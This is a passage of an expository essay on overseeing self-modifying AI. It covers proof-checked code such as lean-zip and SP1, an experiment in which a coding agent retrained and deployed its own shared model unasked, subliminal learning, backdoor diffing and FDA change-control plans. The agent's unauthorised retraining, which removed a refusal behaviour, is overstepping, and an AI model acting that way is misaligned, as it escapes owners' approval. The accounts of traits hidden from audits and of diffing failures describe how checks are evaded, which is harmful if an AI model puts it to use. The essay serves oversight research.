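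Yudkowsky and Herreshoff analysed this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarises their result, an agent can prove that its successor's logic is consistent only if that logic is weaker than its own. One could therefore start with a strong logic and weaken it with each rewrite. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, and continue in the same way to T₁₀₀. A machine that starts with T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. After a hundred rewrites, the machine is left with T₀ and none of the extra assumptions.

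A more practical solution is to keep part of the machine fixed. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes letting the successor prove theorems but not act on them, which for a self-modifying machine could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The machine could then rewrite its proof searcher freely, because the original checker would still examine every proof before the machine acted on it. This design gives up Schmidhuber's goal of a machine that can rewrite everything, but it makes human inspection much easier because the checker doesn't change and people only have to read it once.

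Jared Davis built the theorem prover Milawa, completed in 2009, on a fixed checker. He used this simple checker, A, to verify a more powerful one, B, then used B to verify C, and so on. Moore explains in *Milawa* that if the final prover accepts a formula, a proof exists that A would accept, given enough time and memory. This guarantee avoids Löb's theorem because it concerns only whether a proof exists. To conclude that the formula is true, people still need other reasons to trust A. *Metamath Zero* (2019) observes that a theorem prover that proves itself correct is a kind of circular proof.

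Other proposals change how the agent reasons. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about themselves, and offers two replacements. Logical induction, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes, gives unproved statements something like probabilities by treating them as stocks whose prices change as more theorems are proved. An agent could then be highly confident in its successor without a proof. *Seeking Collaborators* reports only a limited result of this kind so far. *Working through a small tiling result* has the program prove that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly, and warns that the method is likely to be brittle.

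### How an AI wrote lean-zip

Löb's theorem does not prevent anyone from proving that an ordinary program, such as a file compressor, meets its specification. The main obstacle has been cost. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) says that verified code is still expensive enough to be rare in production, although language models can speed up the work. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leo de Moura, who created the proof system Lean, reports that one mathematician with an AI agent formalised the Prime Number Theorem in three weeks, while an earlier version had taken dozens of people over a year.

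Lean is both a programming language and a proof checker. Its kernel, a few thousand lines of code, checks every step of every proof, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. The lean-zip project began in early 2026, when Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude convert zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean with minimal guidance. Claude wrote a readable version, got it to pass zlib's existing tests, and proved its main properties. It then began work on a faster version, to be proved equivalent to the readable one.

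Its main theorem is that for every input x shorter than 1 gigabyte, and every compression level,

decompress(compress(x, level)) = x.

The size limit has nothing to do with compression. Claude needed some bound to complete its proof and chose one that was large enough.

lean-zip does not rewrite itself. It is still a good test of proof as a substitute for review, because an AI wrote both the code and the proofs, and a user can have Lean check the proofs without reading the code.

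### 105 million executions

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer used a Claude agent to fuzz lean-zip in April 2026. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see what makes it fail. The programmer first deleted the theorems and documentation so that evidence of correctness would not lead the agent to stop early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 attack files based on known faults in zlib. In 105,823,818 executions, it found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, but it found two other problems.

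One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed contents, and lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory without comparing the figure with the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes crashed the program. The standard unzip program checks the figure first. Nobody had proved any theorems about this part of lean-zip.

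The more serious fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every running Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, but a 64-bit computer's arithmetic wraps round to zero at 2⁶⁴. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and may read far more data into them, overwriting other memory. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. Lean's proofs assume that the runtime works, so no theorem about lean-zip could have revealed it.

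An archive could trigger the runtime fault only because the archive reader passed on the false size without checking it. A specification requiring the reader to reject impossible sizes would have prevented this, though other Lean programs would still have been exposed to the fault.

### Whether the test vindicates the proofs

In *Formally Verified Code*, Bowne and Spindler (2026) note that both faults lay outside the verified code and conclude that formal verification works. A 2011 study of CompCert, a verified C compiler, supports this view. The study, which the tester cites, found no bugs in the compiler's verified optimisation stages but some in its unverified front end.

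They are right about the theorems, since the test contradicts none of them. But the test is weaker evidence for the theorems than it first appears. Fuzzers mostly look for crashes and memory faults, and Lean's type system prevents many memory faults even in programs with no theorems. The Claude agent gave the type system much of the credit. So part of the good result probably comes from the choice of language and would have occurred without the round-trip proof.

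The objection also doesn't justify the broader claims people made about lean-zip. De Moura's *Lean* slides (2026) for a talk on 30 March said the AI had proved the code correct and added "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." Even the main theorem does not cover every input, because of the 1-gigabyte limit. De Moura's *Lean* slides of 8 May (2026) still called the code proved correct, but specified "round-trip correctness".

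The tester made a similar mistake, listing archive handling as part of the verified code when describing the setup, although the tester later explains in the same article that it had no theorems. If somebody who spent a weekend attacking the library could get this wrong, an ordinary user easily could too. The test supports the proofs for the code they cover, but a user who had relied on them instead of a review would have installed a program that a 156-byte file could crash.

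### Correct proofs of inadequate specifications

lean-zip's archive reader had no specification. A program can also have a specification, and a correct proof that it meets it, and still be useless. Suppose somebody wants a function that sorts a list:

    Specification:  for every list x, sort(x) is in ascending order.
    Program:        sort(x) = the empty list

An empty list has no items out of order, so the program meets the specification, and a proof checker would rightly accept the proof. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

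A human programmer would be unlikely to write this program, but a system that searches for provable improvements might well find it, because returning an empty list is much faster than sorting. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura writes that "a proof cannot be gamed", unlike tests, which an AI can pass by hard-coding answers. That is true of the proof, but an AI can still exploit gaps in the specification.

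lean-zip's round-trip theorem has a gap of this kind. A "compressor" that returned every file unchanged, paired with a "decompressor" that did the same, would satisfy it perfectly. Nobody needs to worry that lean-zip does this, because it also passed zlib's tests and has proofs about parts of the compression format. But someone who read only the main theorem could not predict that the output would be smaller than the input. The theorem is therefore an incomplete specification, exact about one property and silent on the rest.

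### What the SP1 proofs covered

A larger project shows how hard it can be to tell what a set of proofs covers. SP1 Hypercube, from Succinct Labs, produces cryptographic evidence that a computer correctly ran a program written for RISC-V, an open processor design. In October 2025 Succinct announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had used Lean to verify SP1's handling of 62 RISC-V instructions. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) then compared the announcement with the proofs.

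Ordinary testing revealed the bug. SP1 failed two of the 64 tests in an official RISC-V suite, one for an instruction it had never implemented. The other was for JALR, which makes a program jump to an address. To get the address, a RISC-V processor adds two numbers and then sets the last binary digit of the sum to zero, so a sum of 1001 means a jump to address 1000. SP1 skipped this last step and crashed because 1001 is not a multiple of 4.

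The proof of SP1's theorem about JALR was valid, but the theorem assumed that the sum before rounding was a multiple of 4, which excludes 1001. According to a comment in the source, this assumption was unproved, but a newer version could prove it. Gunton regards the bug as outside the project's scope, because the goal was only to show that SP1 never accepts a wrong result, and here SP1 failed to handle a valid program. Compilers rarely produce such addresses, and Succinct fixed the bug in version 6.1.0.

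Alex Hicks then had a language model list every theorem with its assumptions and judge whether they were reasonable. The following count combines the results of this audit with the JALR finding.

| Instructions | Claimed | Properly proved | Problems with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 | One theorem had contradictory assumptions |
| Jumps and branches | 10 | 7 | JALR excluded valid inputs; two had no theorem |
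| Memory | 11 | 4 | Six proofs were unfinished, four of them for the wrong specification; one had no theorem |
| Total | 62 | 51 | |

The contradictory assumptions came from a copying mistake. The theorem required the same value to be both 0 and 1, so it applied to no case, and Lean accepted it because anything follows from a contradiction. The instruction itself turned out to work correctly. In the four theorems with the wrong specification, somebody had compared instructions that load two or four bytes with one that loads a single byte, so finishing those proofs would have proved the wrong thing.

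An AI was useful here, although AI reviewers did badly at a very similar task with instruction files. The difference is probably that this AI could compare each theorem with an official standard.

### The trusted base under a proof

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof to apply to the program that actually runs. Gunton's list includes the logic and the kernel that checks it, the specification, the wording and assumptions of the theorems, and any tool that translates the program into the proof system. For a program that runs in Lean, as lean-zip does, it also includes the runtime. Even the kernel can fail. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) reported in August that a malicious program could make the kernel accept a proof that 0 = 1. Lean's developers had already fixed the fault in the test build of 29 July.

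Developers can shrink the trusted base by proving more of it. In *The Reflective Milawa Theorem Prover is Sound*, Davis and Myreen (2015) used a different prover, HOL4, to verify Milawa's 1,700-line kernel, and combined this with a proof about the runtime, down to the machine code. A comparable proof for Lean's runtime would have had to deal with the sum that wrapped round to 23. People would still have had to trust HOL4 and the hardware.

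A further problem for a self-modifying system is that a proof applies to only one version of the code. Gunton found that SP1's proof files did not record which version of SP1 they described, and his team did not update the proofs after the JALR fix. He recommends translating the code and rebuilding the proofs on every relevant commit. A self-modifying system could do this automatically and reject any rewrite whose proofs no longer worked. People would then have to read only the changes to specifications, assumptions or other parts of the trusted base.

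Somebody also has to stop the system from changing those parts unnoticed. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Succinct describes a later project in which Claude wrote both the theorem statements and the proofs, under human supervision. An instruction file prohibited the agents from changing definitions or theorem statements without explicit instructions. The agents also updated that file with useful patterns of argument and mistakes to avoid. The rule protecting the specifications was therefore in a file that the agents could edit, like the rule in OpenClaw's SOUL.md that agents must report their changes. It would be safer to have a script block any commit that changes a theorem statement until a person approves it, provided the agents could not edit the script.

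## An agent that retrained its own model: changes in weights

A script that holds back changes to theorem statements could just as easily hold back a change to a model's weights, but a person who opened the new weights file would find nothing readable in it. In September 2026 Irregular, an AI security company, published an experiment in which researchers asked a coding agent only to fix some wrong outputs, and the agent changed the weights of the model it ran on.

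### The kelp translator

Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes a system built on one open-weights model, which anyone can download and retrain. One copy of the model ran a coding agent, and a second ran an application that the agent maintained. Both copies loaded from the same stored file. Organisations that host their own models may well reuse one capable model this way.

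The application translated ordinary requests into kelp, a query language that Irregular had invented. Given "in table rows add rating minus 1.09 as a new column", it was supposed to produce:

    kelp.alter(table='rows').derive(rating_new=rating - 1.09)

The system initially scored 0% on a set of held-out test queries. The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle those queries correctly. They didn't mention training, weights or deployment. The agent had access to the application's code, evaluation tools, training tools, the weights and the deployment path. It identified the shared model as the cause of the errors, fine-tuned it (trained it further on new examples) and deployed the new version. The new model then ran the application and all future instances of the agent.

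Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to training tools and weights, and less likely when the researchers had provided a clear fix in the application itself. Ability also mattered, with capable models proposing fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the repository suggested it, though they were less reliable at completing the whole update. So an ordinary maintenance request can lead to retraining when the setting makes it easy. The rate in real companies may differ, since many coding agents have no access to any weights.

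The agent's choice was reasonable engineering, because training is a standard way to improve a model and nobody had told the agent to leave the model alone. Irregular objects to the combination of training and deployment. Each can be legitimate, but together they made a lasting change that nobody had separately authorised.

Retraining could also have effects beyond fixing the reported bug. Irregular showed that an updated model could retain sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the source, and that self-modification had removed a refusal behaviour the model had learned. Both changes affected every service and agent that used the shared model. Edits to a harness also cause unforeseen regressions, but a reviewer can at least read those edits.

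### What a reviewer could inspect

A reviewer of the kelp update could ask for the training examples, the training script, the test scores and the old and new weights.

The training script is ordinary code, so a programmer can learn from it which model the agent started with, how many times training went through the examples, and which parts of the network it could change. Running the script again should produce a similar model. But side effects are hard to predict from the settings, and some settings that look like technical details matter a great deal.

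A high score on held-out kelp queries would be good evidence that the repair worked, because a model is very unlikely to get an invented language right by guessing. It would not be evidence about refusals or anything else outside kelp.

A reviewer who has the training examples can check whether each translation is right and whether the examples include anything they shouldn't. Some methods may leave no examples to check. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a model that edits its weights directly instead of training on data.

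That leaves the weights. A changed line in a text file usually means something by itself, whereas a number in a network has an effect only through the numbers it connects to. Take a tiny network with two units. One multiplies the input x by 3, the other multiplies it by 5, and the output is 2 times the first result plus 7 times the second:

2(3x) + 7(5x) = 41x.

Now swap the two units, along with their connections:

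7(5x) + 2(3x) = 41x.

A diff would mark all four stored numbers as changed, although the network gives the same output for every input. Conversely, a new behaviour may come from small changes spread over many numbers, since researchers have found that the weights of fine-tuned models stay remarkably close to the originals. A reviewer therefore can't judge the importance of an update from how many numbers changed or by how much.

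Cheaper training methods make the diff shorter without making it readable. The most common is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each original matrix of weights W₀ and learns a compact correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

B and A are thin matrices, r is the width they share, called the rank, and α sets the strength of the correction. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a correction of rank 8 consists of 65,536 numbers, and adding it can change all 16.8 million entries of W₀. The reviewer has 1/256 as many numbers to inspect, but still has no description of what they do.

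### Whether reading the training data is enough

The weights are unreadable, and an owner who checks the training data instead may approve a harmful update because the examples look harmless. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from data that has no apparent connection with it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

Their experiment is simple enough to repeat, and Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) did so in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*.

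1. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love a particular animal.
2. They had the teacher continue lists of random numbers, 30,000 times.
3. They filtered out everything except correctly formatted lists and kept 10,000.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on those lists.
5. They asked the student for its favourite animal, and compared its answers with those of a control student, whose lists came from a teacher with no such instruction.

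The effect appeared again in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, for several of the ten animals. It was stronger when the researchers used politicians instead of animals. Among Qwen students trained only on numbers, the control mentioned Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, and the student of the Trump-loving teacher mentioned him in about 78%.

Reading the lists more closely would probably not have helped. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of list apart, and it scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The lists did have oddities, such as frequent use of 123 and 678, but the control lists had the same ones.

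The students also changed in ways unrelated to the names they preferred. After training on the animal lists, Qwen gave a proper one-word answer only about half the time, down from 99%. It had declined to name a favourite politician in 20% to 25% of cases before training on the politician lists, and it declined less often afterwards. This drop in refusals is a mild version of what happened to Irregular's model, and a reader would have found nothing about refusing in the training data.

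The effect also appears in training data more realistic than number lists. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in all eight new tasks it tried and offers a method for screening it out. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models trained on faithful paraphrases of ordinary text picked up the paraphrasing model's favourite animal despite strict content filtering, although only two of five preferences passed on strongly.

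The closest case to a retrained agent is in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), where student agents learned from records of another agent's work after a keyword filter had removed signs of an unsafe habit. The researchers added an AI auditor, which caught all five unsafe records they had planted as a check and flagged one of the 1,200 real records for removal. The students showed the habit in 41.8% of trials with the audit and 35.5% without it. Results varied too widely between training runs for this increase to mean much, but there is no sign that the audit helped.

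Removing a sensitive word from the training signal may not stop a model from learning to produce it either. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, trained students to match a teacher's next-token probabilities, with one name left out of the calculation. The students' probability of producing that name still rose to 0.40 on average, roughly 2,500 times its earlier level. The teacher had also raised the probability of related tokens, and the students picked up the preference for the name through those.

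### When the hidden effect disappears

Not every training set passed on a hidden preference. In the replication, Ministral-8B showed almost no effect, whether the training data was numbers or chess moves. Qwen students whose teachers preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named the preferred animal less often than the control did.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on the rank of the LoRA correction. A preference for cats passed on best at rank 8, and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect was weak or absent at very low or very high ranks, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. The rank is a single number in the training script, and nobody could have told from reading the script which animal preferences would pass on best.

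They also varied the system prompt. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned a wolf, for students of a wolf-loving teacher at rank 8. In the "Qwen" prompt, they told the student that it was Qwen, and in the "ChatGPT" prompt, that it was ChatGPT.

| System prompt in training | Tested with "Qwen" | Tested with none | Tested with "ChatGPT" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Qwen" | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
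| "ChatGPT" | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |
| None | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |

The highest figure in each column comes from using the same prompt for training and testing. The student in the middle row strongly favors wolves under one prompt and is close to normal under the other two.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of LoRA. Their evidence is good for animal preferences in small open models, but the conclusion is too broad, because hidden transfer also occurs in networks that don't use LoRA. Madl repeated another of Cloud's experiments, in which the teacher is a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did and trains only on noise, matching teacher outputs that have nothing to do with digits. It still recognises digits with accuracy well above chance.

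For that small network, Madl could even predict the transfer before training the student, using a measure he calls coverage:

coverage = cos(d₀, u).

Here d₀ is the direction the student's weights would move in at the first step of training, and u is the direction the teacher's weights moved in when it learned the trait. A value near 1 means the student's weights are about to move in the same direction as the teacher's did. Coverage ranked the cases accurately, with a correlation of about 0.95. But Madl could not validate any such advance check for pretrained language models, the ones an owner would want to check.

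Subliminal learning works best when teacher and student start from the same weights, and an agent that writes training examples for its own model meets this condition. Its instruction file is in its prompt as it writes, just as the order to love owls is in the teacher's prompt. A temporary instruction could therefore leave a permanent trace in the weights, though none of these experiments tested this with an agent's own instruction file. Reading the training data still exposes wrong or improper examples, but an owner who finds none can't conclude that training changed nothing else.

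### Model diffing, step by step

Model diffing is the study of what training changed inside a model. Many of its methods compare the activations of the old and new versions. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token as the model reads text. They depend on the text, even though the weights stay the same from one request to the next.

Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced a method called the Activation Difference Lens.

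1. Give both versions the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text, unrelated to the training.
2. At the middle layer, for each of the first five tokens, subtract the old activations from the new: δ = h(new) − h(old).
3. Average δ over all the samples. Differences peculiar to one sample mostly cancel, and any constant shift remains.
4. Turn the average into words. One way is to pass it through the model's final output step, as if it had come from the last layer, and see which tokens rank highest.
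5. Add a scaled-up copy of the average to the new model's activations while it answers everyday requests, and read what it writes.

One test case was a Qwen model that Cloud's team had trained on number lists to love cats. The words from step 4 included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". In step 5, the response to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist included an offer of "cozy cat coffee". The method had recovered a preference that is almost impossible to see in the number lists.

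The researchers tried this on 33 models with known training, including some that had learned false facts and some that had learned to give bad advice. They gave the results to an agent running on GPT-5, which had to describe the purpose of each model's training. Another model graded each description from 1 to 5. Compared with agents that could only chat with the two versions of each model, this agent did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose and over 30 times as well at identifying specific details, which suggests that the chatting agents hardly ever found the details.

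### Where diffing fails

Minder and colleagues suspect that their method works so well because of a flaw in how the test models learned. All the examples in each training set had something in common, so the model developed a constant bias towards it. Mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed the bias. The method would probably work well on a model fine-tuned only on kelp queries, and less well on one also trained on ordinary conversation, which is a sensible way to protect a model's other skills.

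In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, the most thorough comparison of methods so far, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (November 2026) planted backdoors in a small Qwen model. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. The researchers scored each method by how high it ranked a word that revealed the behaviour. For example, if the model secretly steers answers towards whales, a good method should rank "whale" near the top.

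The best single method subtracts the old weights from the new, layer by layer, and finds the few directions in which the change pushes the model's activations hardest. It then estimates what the remaining layers would turn each direction into and converts the result into words. In 11 of 12 settings, the first ten words included a revealing one. The changed weights therefore contain information people can read, once a program has worked out their combined effect.

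A reviewer could not expect the same success in practice. The researchers knew which word to look for, while a reviewer gets a list of candidates and has to guess which ones matter. All the tests used one small model, and every method failed on some backdoor or disguise. A trainer can hide a change from methods that compare activations or outputs, and can use different means to hide it from methods that compare weights, and no single method withstood both kinds of disguise.

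The study also shows how easily a reviewer could misread a diff. For each backdoor, the researchers trained a control model on the same prompts with normal answers. In one case, refusal words ranked high for a model whose backdoor made it comply with harmful requests. This looked like a detection, but comparison with the control showed that it wasn't. Similarly, a reviewer who saw refusal words in a diff of the kelp model would need a control before concluding that the model had stopped refusing.

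More ambitious methods train an extra network, called a crosscoder, to break the activity of both versions into features and pick out those that only one version has. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) finds that existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough for the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning makes. Crosscoders can also show differences that aren't there. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a test on artificial data, where the researchers knew which features the two models shared. A gap that people had attributed to the models appeared or disappeared depending on the size of the crosscoder relative to the number of features.

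A new feature may be real but not come from the training under review. To narrow down the cause, researchers can retrain their feature-finding tool in stages, using the old model with the new data, the new model with the old data, and finally the new model with the new data (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Features that appear only at the last stage are likely to come from the fine-tuning.

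### Diffing and behavioural tests

Behavioural testing is far simpler. To check the kelp model for lost refusals, a reviewer could give the new version a few hundred requests that the old one refused and count how many it still refuses. Unlike a list of words, this measures the fault directly, and it requires no special knowledge of the network.

But a test only helps if somebody thinks to run it, and runs it under the right conditions. Someone fixing a query translator has little reason to check what the model refuses. A tester who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger will probably miss the behaviour. Even the right question can miss a change. In the wolf experiment, a tester who asked the student in the middle row for its favourite animal without a system prompt would have noticed almost nothing. In Irregular's system, the application and the coding agent do different work and presumably have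 different prompts, so finding no problem in one is only weak evidence that the other has none.

A direct test can find a change that inspection missed if the tester knows what to look for. Madl had student models learn from a sycophantic teacher, one that tends to agree with whatever the user claims, but left the obvious words of agreement and correction out of the training signal. The students still picked up about 63% of the teacher's tendency. Four kinds of audit missed it in two families of models, but comparing how often the students agreed with false claims and with true ones showed it clearly.

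Diffing is most useful for deciding what to test. The agent in Minder's experiments formed a guess from the words and then questioned both versions. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words were mostly about finance, such as "stocks", "investments" and "high". When the agent asked about other subjects, it found that the model recommended extreme risks there too. This is encouraging for finding side effects, but the graders in these experiments mainly rewarded the agent for identifying the purpose of the training. The owner of the kelp translator already knows the purpose and needs to find out what else has changed.

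Irregular accepts that the full effects of training are difficult to determine, and its recommendations do not require anyone to read the weights. It wants owners to control whether an agent may modify the model at all and, separately, how they evaluate and approve the new model before deploying it.

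## Medical device law: approving changes before they happen

US medical device law already works somewhat like the approval process that Irregular recommends. A manufacturer can describe in advance how it will change a device's AI and test each change. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises this description, known as a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

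### When a device differs from the one FDA examined

FDA reviews a device as it is when the manufacturer applies. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* points out that an algorithm that keeps learning could become different from the version FDA reviewed. FDA could then no longer be sure that it was safe and effective. Unless FDA has already approved a plan for the change, the manufacturer generally has to apply again whenever a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* argues that the traditional approach suits AI badly because it assumes that a device stays the same throughout its life.

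Most manufacturers have avoided the problem by locking their devices after authorisation, so that the devices do not learn in use. By June 2026 FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning, according to *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026). A company that retrains a locked device in its own laboratory and releases a new version is not strictly running a self-modifying system. But FDA's rules cover these devices as well as ones that update themselves, and in both cases somebody has to establish what changed and whether it did harm.

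### The statute and the guidance

Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. Under title 21 of the U.S. Code, section 360e-4, a manufacturer does not need a new submission for a change consistent with an authorised plan. FDA may require the plan to include performance requirements, labelling that is updated as the device changes, and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended.

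The statute also requires the device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company can't get a weak device authorised by promising to improve it. A manufacturer can also seek clearance by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In that case, it may compare its device only with the version of the marketed device that FDA authorised, before any changes under the plan. Otherwise it could win clearance by matching a version that FDA had never examined.

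FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the details. The current version, issued under the same title in August 2025, keeps the same three-part plan. It also includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes the guidance as non-binding, and a manufacturer may propose another way to meet the law. However, according to the 2024 text, departing from an authorised plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded". Selling such a device across state lines is illegal, and FDA could respond with seizure or an injunction.

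### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. In the 2024 text, FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data to improve performance, making the device compatible with new equipment, and adapting it for a particular group of patients within the population already covered. Every change must stay within the device's intended use. A plan to "improve the model as needed" would presumably fail, because nobody could tell which changes it covered.

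The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will handle data, retrain and test the model, and release updates. It should show which of these methods apply to each change. The manufacturer has to set the pass mark for testing in advance. It should keep the test data away from the people developing the model, and should generally collect the test data at different sites from the training data.

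FDA also wants the new version compared with both the version before it and the original. Suppose a company accepts any update that loses less than 10 percentage points of accuracy against the previous version. Three updates that each lose 6 points would all pass, and only the comparison with the original would reveal the total loss of 18 points.

If a change fails its tests, the protocol should commit the manufacturer to recording the failure and not releasing the change. The manufacturer may test again only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. This prevents it from rerunning a test until the result is favourable.

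The impact assessment lists the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the tests deal with those risks. It should also cover how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. This is sensible because edits to an agent's harness sometimes had quite different effects when combined.

The manufacturer has to document each change and its approval. The quality rules that applied in 2024 required it to keep its records for the expected life of the device, and for at least two years after release. A new version took effect in February 2026, and FDA describes its requirements as substantially similar.

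The labelling should state that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, so that users know an update may change its performance, its inputs or how they use it. After an update, the labelling should describe the change, the data behind it, the device's current performance and how users will learn of changes, for example through a version history. It should not mention changes not yet made to the user's version. FDA also recommends that public documents summarise the planned changes, the tests and the pass marks, though companies may withhold trade secrets.

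A manufacturer generally needs a new submission to change the plan itself. OpenClaw's SOUL.md lacks this protection, since an agent can edit that file without approval.

### A patient monitor, retrained twice

In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, software in an intensive care unit monitors signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer has a plan to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The new version must give significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity, the share of unstable patients it detects, must stay within a set margin of the original's.

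FDA uses letters instead of numbers, so suppose the original model detects 90% of unstable patients and the margin is 3 percentage points. The retrained model gives significantly fewer false alarms. Its sensitivity is 89.5%, and the confidence interval for the difference from the original runs from −2 to +1 points. The model passes because the whole interval is above −3. The manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users and documents the change, and does not need a new submission.

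In the second scenario, the retrained model has the same sensitivity and false alarm rate as before. But the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this. The plan has no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer must make a new submission.

In the second scenario, the model gained a new ability, but the two figures that the plan tracks did not change. The manufacturer noticed this, but FDA does not explain how. A harmful change that did not affect either figure would be just as easy to miss.

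A planned change can also need a new submission if the company doesn't follow the procedure in its plan. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but needs a new submission because it has to use a different standard for the correct answers from the one in its protocol.

### Automatic updates and local versions

Manufacturers must state in the plan whether software will make each change automatically or a person will take part. FDA is willing to consider automatic changes but notes that they add complexity, and it suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on how far such an update can go. It also advises manufacturers to discuss automatic updates with the agency before applying. The 2024 text does not set the limits itself or give a worked example of a device that keeps learning without human involvement.

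The plan must also state whether every device gets the same update. A hospital with unusual patients might benefit from its own version, and FDA allows this if the plan describes which local conditions justify a change. The ventilator example includes an authorised local update, which the manufacturer installs only at the sites where it applies. The labelling must then reflect the version each site uses.

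Local versions make changes harder to trace. If 40 hospitals each receive three updates of their own, there could be 120 versions in addition to the original, and an investigator would need to know which one was running when a patient was harmed. FDA's list of questions for manufacturers covers part of this problem, including how users will see the version number when they review the device's output, how the company will track adverse events for different updates, and whether it has a plan for returning to an earlier version.

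### A lung-scan reader updated under its plan

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from CT scans. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a plan for later changes. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer, IMVARIA.

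The original version used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and combines the two models' results. If the lung capacity is missing, the software uses only the original model. The company tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease correctly identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
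| Patients without it correctly identified | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The plan allowed a margin of 10 percentage points, which was fairly generous, because a 10-point loss in sensitivity would mean missing about eight more of the 83 patients. For sensitivity, the confidence interval for the difference between the versions ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points, so version 2 passed easily. This is good evidence that the update did no serious harm overall, but weak evidence that it helped, because version 2 gave only three more correct answers in each group.

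The company had already used these 300 patients in the study that supported version 1's authorisation. Using them again makes the comparison more precise, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report that none were in the training data. But the developers already knew how version 1 had performed on this group. FDA's questions for manufacturers cover this risk of developers learning too much about test data by reusing it.

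Outsiders can read what the update was for and how it performed, but they can't examine the change itself, because the full design and training procedure are proprietary.

### How many devices have plans

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found that few manufacturers use these plans. Two other studies give different figures.

| Study | Devices counted | Devices with a plan |
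|---|---|---|
| Dabek and colleagues | 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 | 43 (5.4%) |
| *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* | 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 | 28 (16.7%) |
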